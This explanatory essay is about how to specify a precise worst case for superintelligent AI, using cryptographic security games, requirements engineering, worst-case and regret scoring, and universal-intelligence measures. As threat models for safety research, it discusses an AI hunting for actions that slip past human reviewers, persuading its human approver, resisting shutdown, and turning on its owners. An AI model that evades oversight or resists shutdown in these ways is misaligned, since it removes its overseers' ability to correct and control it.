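# Specifying a precise worst-case scenario for superintelligent AI

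## What it means to specify a threat precisely

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would far outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers have argued for decades about whether such a system would endanger humanity, and much of the argument concerns a simple worst case, a machine that is smarter than us and hostile to us. Specifying this scenario precisely means stating assumptions about the machine and its surroundings that are exact enough for someone else to work out whether disaster follows from them. Security engineers do something similar when they write a threat model, which describes what an adversary wants, can do, knows and has access to.

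The worry is older than the field of AI safety. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British mathematician Irving John Good expected an "explosion" once a machine good enough to design a better machine went to work on that task. He thought that whether Utopia or extermination followed would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) begins more hopefully, with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. By this he meant a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, a definition reprinted in Burden and colleagues' history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023). Good argued that after the first such machine people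 would never have to invent anything again, provided it was docile enough to explain how they could control it. The danger is that it might not be, and Good's definition doesn't rule this out because it covers only intellectual ability.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, and he counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He left open whether it is conscious and what it runs on, which could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

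Bostrom described only a mind, whereas Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, also described the situation it might be in. In Yudkowsky's default scenario, a single "seed" AI, built to improve itself, becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology about as fast as physics allows. It then has, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. Yudkowsky leaves open what it would choose to do with that power.

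### What the one-sentence version leaves open

The word "smarter" doesn't specify which tasks count or what the comparison is with. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, requires better performance at nearly all intellectual tasks, but counts only those where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and humans are not already near the ceiling. This excludes noughts and crosses and leaves it unclear whether poetry counts. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion series, shows how easily the meaning of the comparison can change. A machine at least as good as a human at every skill would in practice be far better at many of them. And if the measure is what a company will pay, a microscope might already be "super-human".

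Writers also differ on whom the machine must outperform. Good compared it with any one man and Bostrom with the best human brains. Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, though he granted that they perform tasks no individual can. A machine could therefore outperform every individual and still lose to an institution. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a much higher bar, requiring capabilities that far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) retells Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the world into paperclips. In this version, humanity fails to stop the machine because it is "multiple magnitudes smarter than humanity combined". If the machine were only smarter than the best human, humanity's failure to stop it would need a separate argument. Resources also matter, because a system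 that needs a month in a large data centre to match a good mathematician poses a different danger from one that needs a second on a laptop.

"Hostile" suggests hatred, or at least a grudge. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard argument against inferring an AI's motives from its intelligence. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on Boracay. This is a claim about what is possible, and he adds that it does not make any particular goal easy to build in. MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement from the institute that Yudkowsky founded, describes an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. People in its way are obstacles in the same sense that a wall is, and they may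 fare just as badly as if the AI hated them.

A precise specification also states what the system can affect. Yudkowsky contrasts an AI that runs a traffic system, where the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians are at stake, with an AI that has its own nanotechnology and can affect billions. The same intellect could be in either position. Nielsen thinks the power a system confers matters more than who controls it, because a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage at the bidding of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. If he is right, a disaster does not require a hostile machine. That is a good reason not to mistake one worst case for the whole danger, but a specification still needs to state whose aims the system serves.

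Writers also disagree about what counts as losing. Good wrote of extermination and MIRI writes of human extinction. Burden and colleagues include any risk comparable to extinction in moral significance, which can cover futures in which people survive. Another definition is loss of control. Yudkowsky points out that an entity might hold absolute physical power and never exercise it, in which case it would be "effectively nonexistent to us". That outcome might be a catastrophe if the measure is permanent loss of control, but not if the measure is deaths.

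Gaps like these let people disagree without noticing that they have different machines in mind. Yudkowsky ran into the same problem when he tried to say what a perfectly friendly AI would do. He wrote that twenty futurists would give twenty answers, because one pictures a traffic controller and another an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. He made his answer conditional on the situation, and a threat should be specified the same way.

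### Agent, policy, environment and utility function

Four terms from decision theory and AI make the conditions easier to write. The first is "agent", by which theorists mean roughly what Omohundro (2008) calls an artificial intelligence, a system of any design that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Yudkowsky's example of goal-oriented behaviour, a thermostat, is simple enough to illustrate the other three.

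The policy is the rule that determines what the agent does after each possible history of observations and actions. The thermostat's policy is to start the air conditioning when the reading reaches 74 degrees and the heating when it falls to 72. The environment is everything that produces new observations and outcomes in response to those actions, which here means the room, the weather and anyone who opens a door. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes that the agent's choices promote. The thermostat's utility function could be minus the distance in degrees from 73.

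On a hot enough day, the room rises above 75 degrees even with the air conditioning running. The goal and the policy haven't changed, but the policy can't achieve the goal in that heat. What a system can achieve therefore depends on its environment as well as its ability.

An agent that does not know which outcome will follow can weigh each one by its probability. For a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$, the expected utility is

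$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \pi, \mu)\, U(o)$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes. Suppose that the thermostat's usual policy leaves the room at 73 on a mild day (utility 0) and at 76 in a heat wave (utility −3), while a policy of cooling from dawn leaves it at 72 on a mild day and 74 in a heat wave (−1 either way). With a 20 per cent chance of a heat wave the usual policy scores −0.6 and wins. At 40 per cent it scores −1.2 and loses. The goal is the same in both cases, and the best behaviour differs because the environment does.

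Researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence would behave like a maximiser of anything. Burden and colleagues note that humans, the most generally intelligent species they know of, do not obviously choose by maximising a utility function, so human-level intelligence does not require it. They consider it unclear whether superintelligence does. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes but still aims to win. Stockfish is a fair example of pursuing a goal without human-like desire, but it is weaker evidence about systems that act outside a game with fixed rules. A utility function in a specification is therefore best read as an assumption its author has chosen to make.

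### A finished case: the chosen-plaintext game

Cryptographers once said that a good cipher keeps messages secret, which is about as loose as the sentence about hostile machines. In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) argues that the emergence of definitions changed his field more than new algorithms, proofs or technologies did. One of those definitions shows what a finished specification looks like.

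Informally, as the textbook chapter *Security against Chosen Plaintext Attacks* has it, an encrypted message should leak no partial information about the original, such as its last bit or the language of the text. This is awkward to formalise, since there is no end to the things an eavesdropper might learn. Cryptographers therefore use an equivalent definition in the form of a game between an adversary and an honest "challenger". For public-key encryption, where anyone may encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt, the blog post *Why IND-CPA implies randomized encryption* gives these steps:

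1. The challenger generates a public key and a secret key, sends the public key to the adversary and keeps the secret one.
2. The adversary picks two messages of equal length, $M_0$ and $M_1$, and submits both.
3. The challenger picks a random bit $b$, encrypts $M_b$ and sends back the result.
4. The adversary guesses $b$.

When a cipher uses a single secret key, the adversary cannot encrypt messages itself, so the rules let it request encryptions of as many messages as it likes.

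An adversary can win this game half the time by tossing a coin, so the lecture notes *Defining security of cryptographic primitives* count a scheme as secure if the chance of a correct guess is at most $1/2 + f(\eta)$ for some negligible $f$. Here $\eta$ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and "negligible" means that $f$ eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $\eta$. The bound must hold for every adversary whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in $\eta$. An advantage of $2^{-\eta}$ over a coin toss is negligible, but a scheme that allows an advantage of $1/\eta^2$ fails the definition, even though that is only about six chances in 100,000 at $\eta = 128$.

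A scheme that looks sound can fail completely. Suppose a public-key scheme always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, and nobody can recover a message from its ciphertext. The adversary submits "attack" and "defend", encrypts "attack" with the public key, and wins every time by comparing the result with the ciphertext the challenger sent. A scheme that passes must therefore add fresh randomness each time it encrypts.

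The game specifies the adversary's goal (guess $b$), its capability (any computation that finishes in polynomial time), its access (the public key, two messages of its choice and one ciphertext, but never the secret key) and the failure condition (the adversary's winning rate exceeds one half by a non-negligible margin). Nobody had to predict how the adversary would attack. This should matter to anyone writing about superintelligence, because they cannot hope to list the strategies of a system that plans better than any human.

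If one entry changes so that the adversary may also ask for decryptions of other ciphertexts, the definition becomes stricter, and some schemes that pass the original game fail the new one. Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, insists that people construct definitions rather than discover them, so on his account whoever writes a definition has choices to defend. He also suspects that definitions could change other fields.

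### Why the game does not transfer directly

In the chosen-plaintext game, failure means that the adversary's guess equals the bit $b$, which the challenger can check because it created $b$. Extinction and loss of control happen to people, outside any formal game, so a formal statement applies to them only with further assumptions about how its symbols correspond to the world. Cryptography has a milder version of this problem. The game assumes that the challenger keeps the key secret, so a clerk who sells the key can break a real system without disproving the theorem. The problem is more serious for superintelligence because a formal statement can't cover any part of the outcome that matters without such assumptions.

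Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do and under which constraints, has long dealt with this gap. Kaindl and Ferdigg, who believed they were the first to apply it to superintelligence, see the same error in the paperclip machine and in King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. In both cases, somebody stated a requirement imprecisely. They recommend formal logic against ambiguity, but concede that a predicate for "paperclip" still needs grounding in real paperclips, which leaves loopholes, and that requirements engineering has no general solution to incompleteness. Both problems also apply to a failure condition that uses terms such as "human being" or "in control".

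They also borrow a formula for the requirements problem, due to Jureta and colleagues:

$$K, P \mathrel{|\!\sim} G, Q, A$$

The engineer looks for plans $P$ that, together with domain assumptions $K$, satisfy the stakeholders' goals $G$, quality constraints $Q$ and preferences $A$. The inference that they do is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it. Kaindl and Ferdigg observe that these goals all belong to the stakeholders, not the system, whereas a superintelligence would have its own goals and might form new ones while running. They call for an extended theory but do not supply one, and they admit that a malevolent system need not satisfy any requirement, however well stated.

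The formula is more useful for specifying threats if the system's capability and goal replace the plans, and the failure condition replaces the stakeholders' goals. The question is then whether failure follows given $K$. Including $K$ forces the author to write down the assumptions about the world. Kaindl and Ferdigg's optimism about containment is less convincing. They expect that existing methods will most likely suffice for controls such as confining a system to one approved channel. Those methods may well be enough to state such a constraint, but the constraint might not hold against a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's working assumption is that nobody can forcibly constrain one.

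### The five parts of a specification

To be checkable, a worst case must specify five things. The scope is which features the author assumes to be as bad as possible and which stay at realistic values. The capability is what the system could achieve in a given setting if it tried, whatever its actual goal. The goal is what the system's choices promote. The setting covers access, resources, permissions, time, the number of copies and any opponents. The failure condition is the threshold at which an outcome counts as the catastrophe. Unlike Yudkowsky's default scenario, the chosen-plaintext game specifies all five.

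| Part | Chosen-plaintext game | Yudkowsky's default scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Worst possible method of attack and choice of messages; honest challenger | Extreme speed and extent of self-improvement, which he also thought the likeliest case |
| Capability | Any polynomial-time computation | Superintelligence, reached through self-improvement |
| Goal | Guess which message the challenger encrypted | Open |
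| Setting | Public key, two chosen messages, one ciphertext, no secret key | A single system with nanotechnology and nearly absolute physical power |
| Failure condition | Success above one half by more than a negligible amount | None stated |

Whether the scenario is a threat depends on the two entries missing from the right-hand column. Yudkowsky used the scenario to describe a possible good future, in which the superintelligence becomes a "Sysop" that makes it impossible to kill, harm or alter anyone without permission and otherwise leaves people free. If the same machine in the same position had the goal of making paperclips, the result would be Bostrom's disaster. A reader who regards life under a Sysop as a permanent loss of human control would count that outcome as a failure too, changing only the last entry.

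## Choosing which worst case is meant

People may mean different things by the worst case for a machine. Some mean an adversary that studies the safeguards and picks whatever action defeats them. Others mean bad luck, where nobody is working against us but every uncertain factor, such as the result of a training run, goes wrong. Still others mean the outcome with the worst value, however it comes about. The scope of a specification has to state which meaning its author intends, because each calls for different defences and the machine that counts as the worst case can differ between them.

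An adversary and a run of bad luck might cause the same loss, but a defence that works against one can fail against the other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a formal version of this point in an exchange with Yudkowsky, reprinted in *Can noise have power?*. If an algorithm's inputs come from a fixed probability distribution, random choices never help, because at least one of the fixed strategies in any random mixture does as well as the mixture. But random choices sometimes help if the algorithm is judged by how it does on its worst input. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors, and a burglar uses the left door 70 per cent of the time. The guard catches him 70 per cent of the time by always watching the left door, and half the time by tossing a coin. If the burglar instead learns the guard's rule before picking a door, always watching the left door never catches him,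 while the coin still works half the time, provided he can't see the result. A scenario with an adversary therefore has to state what the adversary knows when it chooses.

Tobias Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* treats suffering on an astronomical scale as the outcome that is worst in value, where many writers would name human extinction. Baumann uses "worst-case AI safety" for technical work that reduces the risks of such suffering, known as s-risks. This work has a narrower aim than most safety research, which tries to achieve alignment, meaning that a system reliably pursues human values. Worst-case AI safety tries to prevent an advanced AI from creating vast suffering as a means to some other end, and to stop conflicts that involve AI systems from escalating into something terrible. This includes ensuring that nobody has reason to extort the AI by threatening to cause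 suffering, and that the AI does not carry out such threats itself.

The most hostile AI may not produce the worst outcome. A system indifferent to people might kill everyone and leave nobody to suffer, whereas extortion works only on a system that cares about something its enemy can harm. One reader replied to Baumann that the worst failures would come from alignment that works in some respects and goes wrong in others. The objection in another reply was that a completely misaligned AI could also cause suffering incidentally or fight other AIs. Whoever is right, an author who makes the goal as hostile as possible still has to rank the outcomes in the failure condition.

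### Reasons to assume the worst

If someone calls a pessimistic assumption far-fetched, how to answer depends on why the assumption was made. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) listed several reasons that people confuse with one another, and said he had confused two of them until the day before he wrote it.

Sometimes an intelligent system is working against us. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps, Shlegeris expects the AI to find a trap they miss. Even if only a small fraction of possible actions would be devastating, the AI is searching for exactly those. Shlegeris would therefore agree with the objector that the action is strange, but point to the process that selects for actions like it. The objector has to show that no such selection is happening, or that the bad actions don't exist or are too hard to find.

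Unlike an adversary, training isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model, though it may well do so if most of the policies it could find are dangerous. If half of those policies were safe, Shlegeris says, we would have an even chance of surviving, and making the dangerous ones rarer would improve our odds. By contrast, blocking half of an adversary's attacks might achieve nothing, since it can use the other half. The argument about training therefore fails if dangerous policies are rare, and the right reply to someone who objects that they are rare is to argue about the distribution of policies and claim that they aren't.

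Cryptographers find it convenient to assume the worst, that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know that usually nobody is listening, but a method that works under that assumption also works in easier cases. Shlegeris describes alignment researchers who similarly design a training method as if they had no tools for looking inside the model. They don't believe they will lack such tools, but they want a method that works without them. They can agree that their scenario is surprisingly bad and still keep working on it until someone convinces them that their assumptions make the problem impossible.

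Effort may also matter more in some worlds than in others. Suppose that the chance of success $p$ follows a logistic curve, rising in an S shape as progress increases relative to the difficulty of the problem. The slope of the curve is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the odds are even and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1 or 99 per cent, so a little progress raises the chance of success about 25 times as much when the odds are even. Someone who thinks doom unlikely should therefore work on worlds that are worse than they expect, and can tell the objector that these worlds offer the most leverage. Someone who puts doom above 50 per cent should work on worlds that are better than they expect. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt replied that the choice also depends on where everyone else is working and how tractable each world is. This argument gives no reason to work on the very worst world,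 where nothing would help.

Unlikely failures can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will poison an AI's training data by joining the people who label it, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. A software engineer in the discussion recalled a mortgage start-up whose app needed a dozen outside services, each working at least 95 per cent of the time. If each worked exactly 95 per cent of the time and failed independently, all twelve would work together only 54 per cent of the time. So one can think a particular failure probably won't happen and still want to prevent it.

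Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris thanks for her help, suggested distinguishing when we should believe that things will go badly from when we should work on worlds where they do. The presence of an adversary and a high proportion of dangerous policies are reasons to believe things will go badly, while generality and leverage are reasons to work on worlds where they do. One reviewer complained that the post only lists things to say when challenged, without bringing out deep differences between the arguments. Phuong's distinction matters for a specification, at least, because a scenario chosen for generality is not a forecast and gives no evidence that disaster is likely.

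### Four ways to score a design

The choice of worst case can change which safeguard looks best. Let $L(d, s)$ be the loss that a design $d$ suffers in scenario $s$, and let $p(s)$ be the probability of that scenario. The design's best-case, average-case and worst-case losses are

$$\min_s L(d,s), \qquad \sum_s p(s)\,L(d,s), \qquad \max_s L(d,s).$$

The quantile-case loss at level $q$ is the smallest number $\ell$ such that the loss is at most $\ell$ with probability at least $q$. Engineers who run large websites use this measure when they report the response time that 95 per cent of requests stay within.

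Suppose a company can deploy an AI system in two ways. Under design A, the system acts freely. Under design B, a person approves each action, which wastes time every day but limits the damage if something goes badly wrong.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the system works well (probability 0.90) | 0 | 20 |
| Loss if it makes ordinary mistakes (0.09) | 10 | 20 |
| Loss if it turns on its owners (0.01) | 1000 | 100 |
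| Best case | 0 | 20 |
| Average case | 10.9 | 20.8 |
| 95th percentile | 10 | 20 |
| Worst case | 1000 | 100 |
| Worst case, with the adversary described below | 1000 | 1000 |

Design A is better on every measure except the worst case. It does well at the 95th percentile because that measure ignores the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, where A's disaster lies. At any level above the 99th percentile, A's loss rises to 1000 and B's only to 100. The average depends heavily on the estimate of 0.01 for the chance that the system turns on its owners. If that chance were a little over 2 per cent, with the other two scenarios in the same ratio as before, B would have the lower average loss too. Probably no one could estimate such a chance for a superintelligence to within a factor of two, which is a good reason to look at the worst case, since it uses no probabilities.

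But the worst case depends on which scenarios the author admits. If the author adds one in which a superintelligent adversary can talk the human approver into anything, both designs lose 1000 in the worst case. Their worst cases then no longer show which design is better, even though B is still as good a precaution against everything else. An all-powerful system, like the one in Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, would remove the differences between external safeguards of any kind.

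Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty with computer memory, as Roughgarden explains in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*. A computer keeps only $k$ pages of data in fast memory and has to discard one whenever it needs room for another. Discarding the least recently used page usually works better than discarding the page that arrived first, because programs tend to return to data they have just used. But someone who knows the rule can always request the page just discarded. Under either rule, every requested page is then missing from fast memory, although choosing which pages to discard with knowledge of future requests would lead to at most one miss in every $k$ requests. To compare the rules usefully, researchers stated how much requests tend to repeat and took the worst case within that limit.

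Roughgarden says that, outside security, it is "rather paranoid and incoherent" to suppose that the input is chosen to defeat the algorithm. That is a fair criticism of treating bad luck as an adversary, but it has less force against a scenario with a superintelligent adversary, which is clearly a security problem.

### Is the worst case too hard?

In his reply to Shlegeris, Steinhardt wrote that he expected most worst-case assumptions to make the alignment problem impossible. He doubted, for instance, that anyone could make a language model withstand every hostile input with the techniques of the time, and he thought even a fairly restricted adversary would win unless the defenders gave up accuracy. He had once entered a competition of this kind and, by his own account, failed totally, but he still thought researchers would learn something by trying. He had more hope for assumptions grounded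 in experiments, and he thought many of these would continue to hold until artificial general intelligence.

Others find the worst case easier to work with. One participant called it about the simplest assumption possible, after assuming the problem never comes up, and added that proofs about the average case tend to be painful and to come later. Roughgarden agrees that the worst case is often more tractable. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story ending in what he calls egregious misalignment. He grants that this is a much more demanding standard and may be impossible to meet. But it is often easier to think of a story in which a method fails than to find out how the method behaves in practice, so he can test and discard ideas quickly.

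Part of the disagreement disappears once the task is clear. Finding the design with the smallest worst-case loss can be easy, because only one scenario matters for each design. Finding a design whose worst-case loss is acceptable is harder than finding one whose average loss is acceptable, since the average can never exceed the worst case. In the table above, before the adversary arrives, a company that can tolerate a loss of 50 could accept either design on average but neither in the worst case. Steinhardt wants an acceptable design, so the ease of finding the least bad one doesn't address his worry.

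Another suggestion in the thread was to aim for low regret, which measures how much worse a design does than the best available alternative in the same scenario. Design A's greatest regret is 900, when the system turns on its owners. Design B's is 20, when the system works well. Both designs lose the same amount to the adversary, so including that scenario adds no regret and B still has the lower maximum. This helps a company that has to choose between A and B, but it doesn't make a loss of 1000 tolerable, and the ranking could change if somebody found a third design that did better.

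*Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, a newsletter issue that reports Christiano's views, suggests that even a proof that the problem is impossible to solve would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems. That seems right if the proof's assumptions fit the systems that companies want to build, but a proof that nobody can contain an omnipotent machine would give them little reason to stop.

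### Assuming the worst about some things only

Steinhardt's compromise is partial specification, which means making a few statistical assumptions and assuming the worst about everything else. Slides by Percy Liang (2017) describe one attempt, a method for estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled test examples. It assumes that each example has three parts that are independent of one another once the correct label is fixed.

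In a simplified case, two independent witnesses each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $a$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. If they agree 82 per cent of the time and do better than chance, each must be right 90 per cent of the time, and we can work this out without knowing the correct answers. But if both repeat the same rumour, they can agree every time and be right only half the time. Steinhardt later judged his statistical assumptions unreasonable and the method far too brittle in practice. His doctoral thesis, *Robust learning* (2018), makes a milder assumption. Its algorithms give robust estimates as long as certain moments of the data, such as the variance, stay within bounds.

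David Dalrymple (2022), in *AI Neorealism*, proposed what he calls a quasi-worst-case assumption for training. Many functions can do equally well on a training objective but behave differently elsewhere, and Dalrymple assumes that "ties are broken in favour of functions with the worst existential-risk implications". For example, two models might score the same on every training task, though one would obey an order to shut down and the other would resist. If training never tests shutdown, he assumes that we get the one that resists. That model no longer ties if the objective includes a guarantee of shutdown within a time limit, so the assumption no longer selects it.

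Unlike a full worst case, this assumption leaves designers able to help by improving the training objective. Dalrymple also takes the worst function for a whole class of possible worlds, not for ours in particular, so it may still be possible to hide facts about our world from even an arbitrarily powerful model. He describes the tie-breaking as bad luck with the random starting point of training, but an enemy who controlled the tie-break would make the same choice. As a prediction, the assumption therefore conflicts with Shlegeris's point that training isn't adversarial. Dalrymple defends it by arguing that the functions training favours may change abruptly in larger models, so the behaviour of current models is a poor guide. The assumption makes most sense as a precaution when we don't know which functions training will favour.

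Governments use a looser compromise. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country, describes each risk by a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The pandemic scenario assumes that half the population falls ill, though the true figure could be higher or lower. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses the same method, explains that its scenarios are not predictions. Officials write the scenario first and then assess how likely it is and how much harm it would do. They give the pandemic a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years. They assess malicious risks such as cyber attacks over only two years, because those threats change faster.

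The convention lets officials compare floods with power cuts, which they couldn't do if one department described its most likely case and another its most extreme. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "plausible". Older official guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, asked for a scenario that was "challenging yet plausible", and the 2026 guide relies on panels of experts to challenge each scenario. The guide's lowest likelihood band covers anything below 0.2 per cent, so the 1 per cent disaster in the loss table would stay in and B would win. People disagree about whether the superintelligent adversary would stay in. The guide lists the evolving impact of AI among chronic risks, which the government assesses by a separate method because they build up over years.

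### How to fill in the scope line

Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* shows why setting every feature of a scenario to its worst value may not give the worst case. Planners build a scenario by choosing features, such as how soon advanced AI arrives or how hard alignment is, and giving each a value. The worst value of one feature can depend on the value of another. For example, advanced AI in twenty years could be worse than in five, though it sounds safer, if alignment turns out to be easy and the benefits are large. Planners also can't check every combination by hand, since one list of 14 features, by Kilian and colleagues, yields 15,116,544 of them.

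The rule is to mark each feature that matters as either "worst" or "realistic", and to justify both:

1. For each "worst" feature, give the range of values allowed, and state whether an adversary, chance or the author's ranking of outcomes picks from it. If it is an adversary, state what it knows when it picks.
2. For each "realistic" feature, give the value and the evidence for it.
3. Give the reason for the pessimism, so that readers know whether the scenario is a forecast or a test.
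4. Check that two plainly different safeguards can still get different results. If every safeguard fails equally, narrow a range, or state openly that the scenario is meant to show that safeguards of this kind cannot work.

A scope line for a superintelligence might then read: "We assume the worst about the system's actions and its goal. It chooses its actions knowing everything about the safeguards except how their random choices turn out, and its goal is the most dangerous of those that fit its training equally well. We make realistic assumptions about physics, the computing power available in 2026 and how fast institutions react. We chose this case because a safeguard that works here should also work against weaker systems." Choosing a worst case for its generality implies nothing about how likely such a system is.

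## Defining capability by a single score of intelligence

The capability part of a specification would be easy to write if a single number measured how intelligent any system is. An author could assume a score far above any human's and then specify the goal. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a number in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence, drew from them the idea of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this idea into a formula.

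### How the score works

After each of the agent's actions, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head earns 50 cents a round on average, compared with 25 cents for always guessing two. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count of the results can switch to a better guess.

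The score of a policy $\pi$ adds up its results over all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is $\pi$'s expected total reward in the environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$, the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter measure it on one fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for each extra bit.

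Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58. They want to reward agents for expecting the simpler pattern, so they give simpler environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weights must be unequal, because a finite total can't be spread evenly over infinitely many environments, but that doesn't show that these weights are right.

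Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is only one environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that remembers which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher.

The highest score goes to AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI starts by giving every computable environment $\mu$ a probability proportional to $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, works out the expected reward of every course of action, and takes the first step of the best one. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment.

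AIXI doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who gives the player a $10 note each time the player says yes, but shoots the player for saying yes in the thirteenth round. An unintelligent player who happens to say no in that round would outlive an intelligent one. AIXI is best only on average, with simple environments counting most, and in that sense Legg and Hutter took it to be the upper bound on intelligence. Its top position is partly a result of how they made their score, which they derived from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations.

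### Changing the reference machine

Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. Policy P earns 1 in X and nothing in Y, while policy Q does the reverse. On one reference machine, the shortest program for X is 1 bit long and the shortest for Y is 3 bits long. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score when X has length 1 and Y length 3 | Score when X has length 3 and Y length 1 |
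|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Policy Q | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

P is four times as intelligent as Q on the first machine and a quarter as intelligent on the second, although neither policy's behavior has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that switching reference machines could change the rankings. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed extra program, so the switch changes $K$ by at most a constant number of bits and each weight by at most a constant factor. In the example, the constant is 2 bits and the factor is 4, which is enough to reverse the order. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems if the reference machines were simple.

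### Leike and Hutter's bad priors

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much can go wrong when the machine is chosen badly. They point out that the machine affects AIXI as well as the score, because it sets AIXI's prior, the probabilities AIXI assigns to environments before it has observed anything.

Leike and Hutter's first result concerns an agent with a finite lifetime, which cares only about the rewards of its first $m$ steps. For example, the lifetime might be one step, in an environment that gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. Leike and Hutter build a new machine whose programs start with an extra bit. If the bit is 0, the machine runs the rest of the program as before, and if it is 1, the machine swaps the buttons first. Every old program now has two equally long versions, so each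 button has an expected reward of 0.5. For a longer lifetime, the machine reads $m$ extra bits, one for each action, and the same thing happens at every step. All policies then have the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal and gets the maximum score.

Their second result is the "dogmatic" prior. Choose any policy $\pi$ that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. Now imagine a threatening environment. It behaves just as AIXI would ordinarily expect for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The argument has four steps:

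1. The new prior gives the threatening environment a weight of $1/2$ and AIXI's ordinary expectations a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, for some small $\varepsilon$.
2. While AIXI follows $\pi$, both predict the same observations, so no evidence ever counts against the threat. Its probability stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$.
3. If AIXI departs from $\pi$, it gets further reward only if the threat is false, so it can expect at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.
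4. If AIXI keeps to $\pi$, it expects whatever $\pi$ would ordinarily earn. As long as this is more than $\varepsilon$, keeping to $\pi$ is the only optimal action.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI assigns the threat a probability of about 99 per cent and expects less than 0.01 from departing from $\pi$. AIXI therefore keeps following $\pi$ when it is worth 0.02, even if another policy would earn 0.9, and never learns that the threat was false.

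This makes it easy to give AIXI a terrible score. If a computable policy scores close to the minimum, AIXI with the dogmatic prior for that policy will copy it for as long as the rewards matter much, and so will score close to the minimum too. AIXI can also score badly if it is left unchanged and the machine used to define the score is changed instead. Suppose nearly all the weight falls on an environment that gives the lowest reward forever after AIXI's first action and the highest reward forever after any other. AIXI then scores almost 0, while agents that start differently can score almost 1. By a similar construction, any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

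Pareto optimality is a weaker standard, but it doesn't distinguish between policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy does, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes a rival for acting differently.

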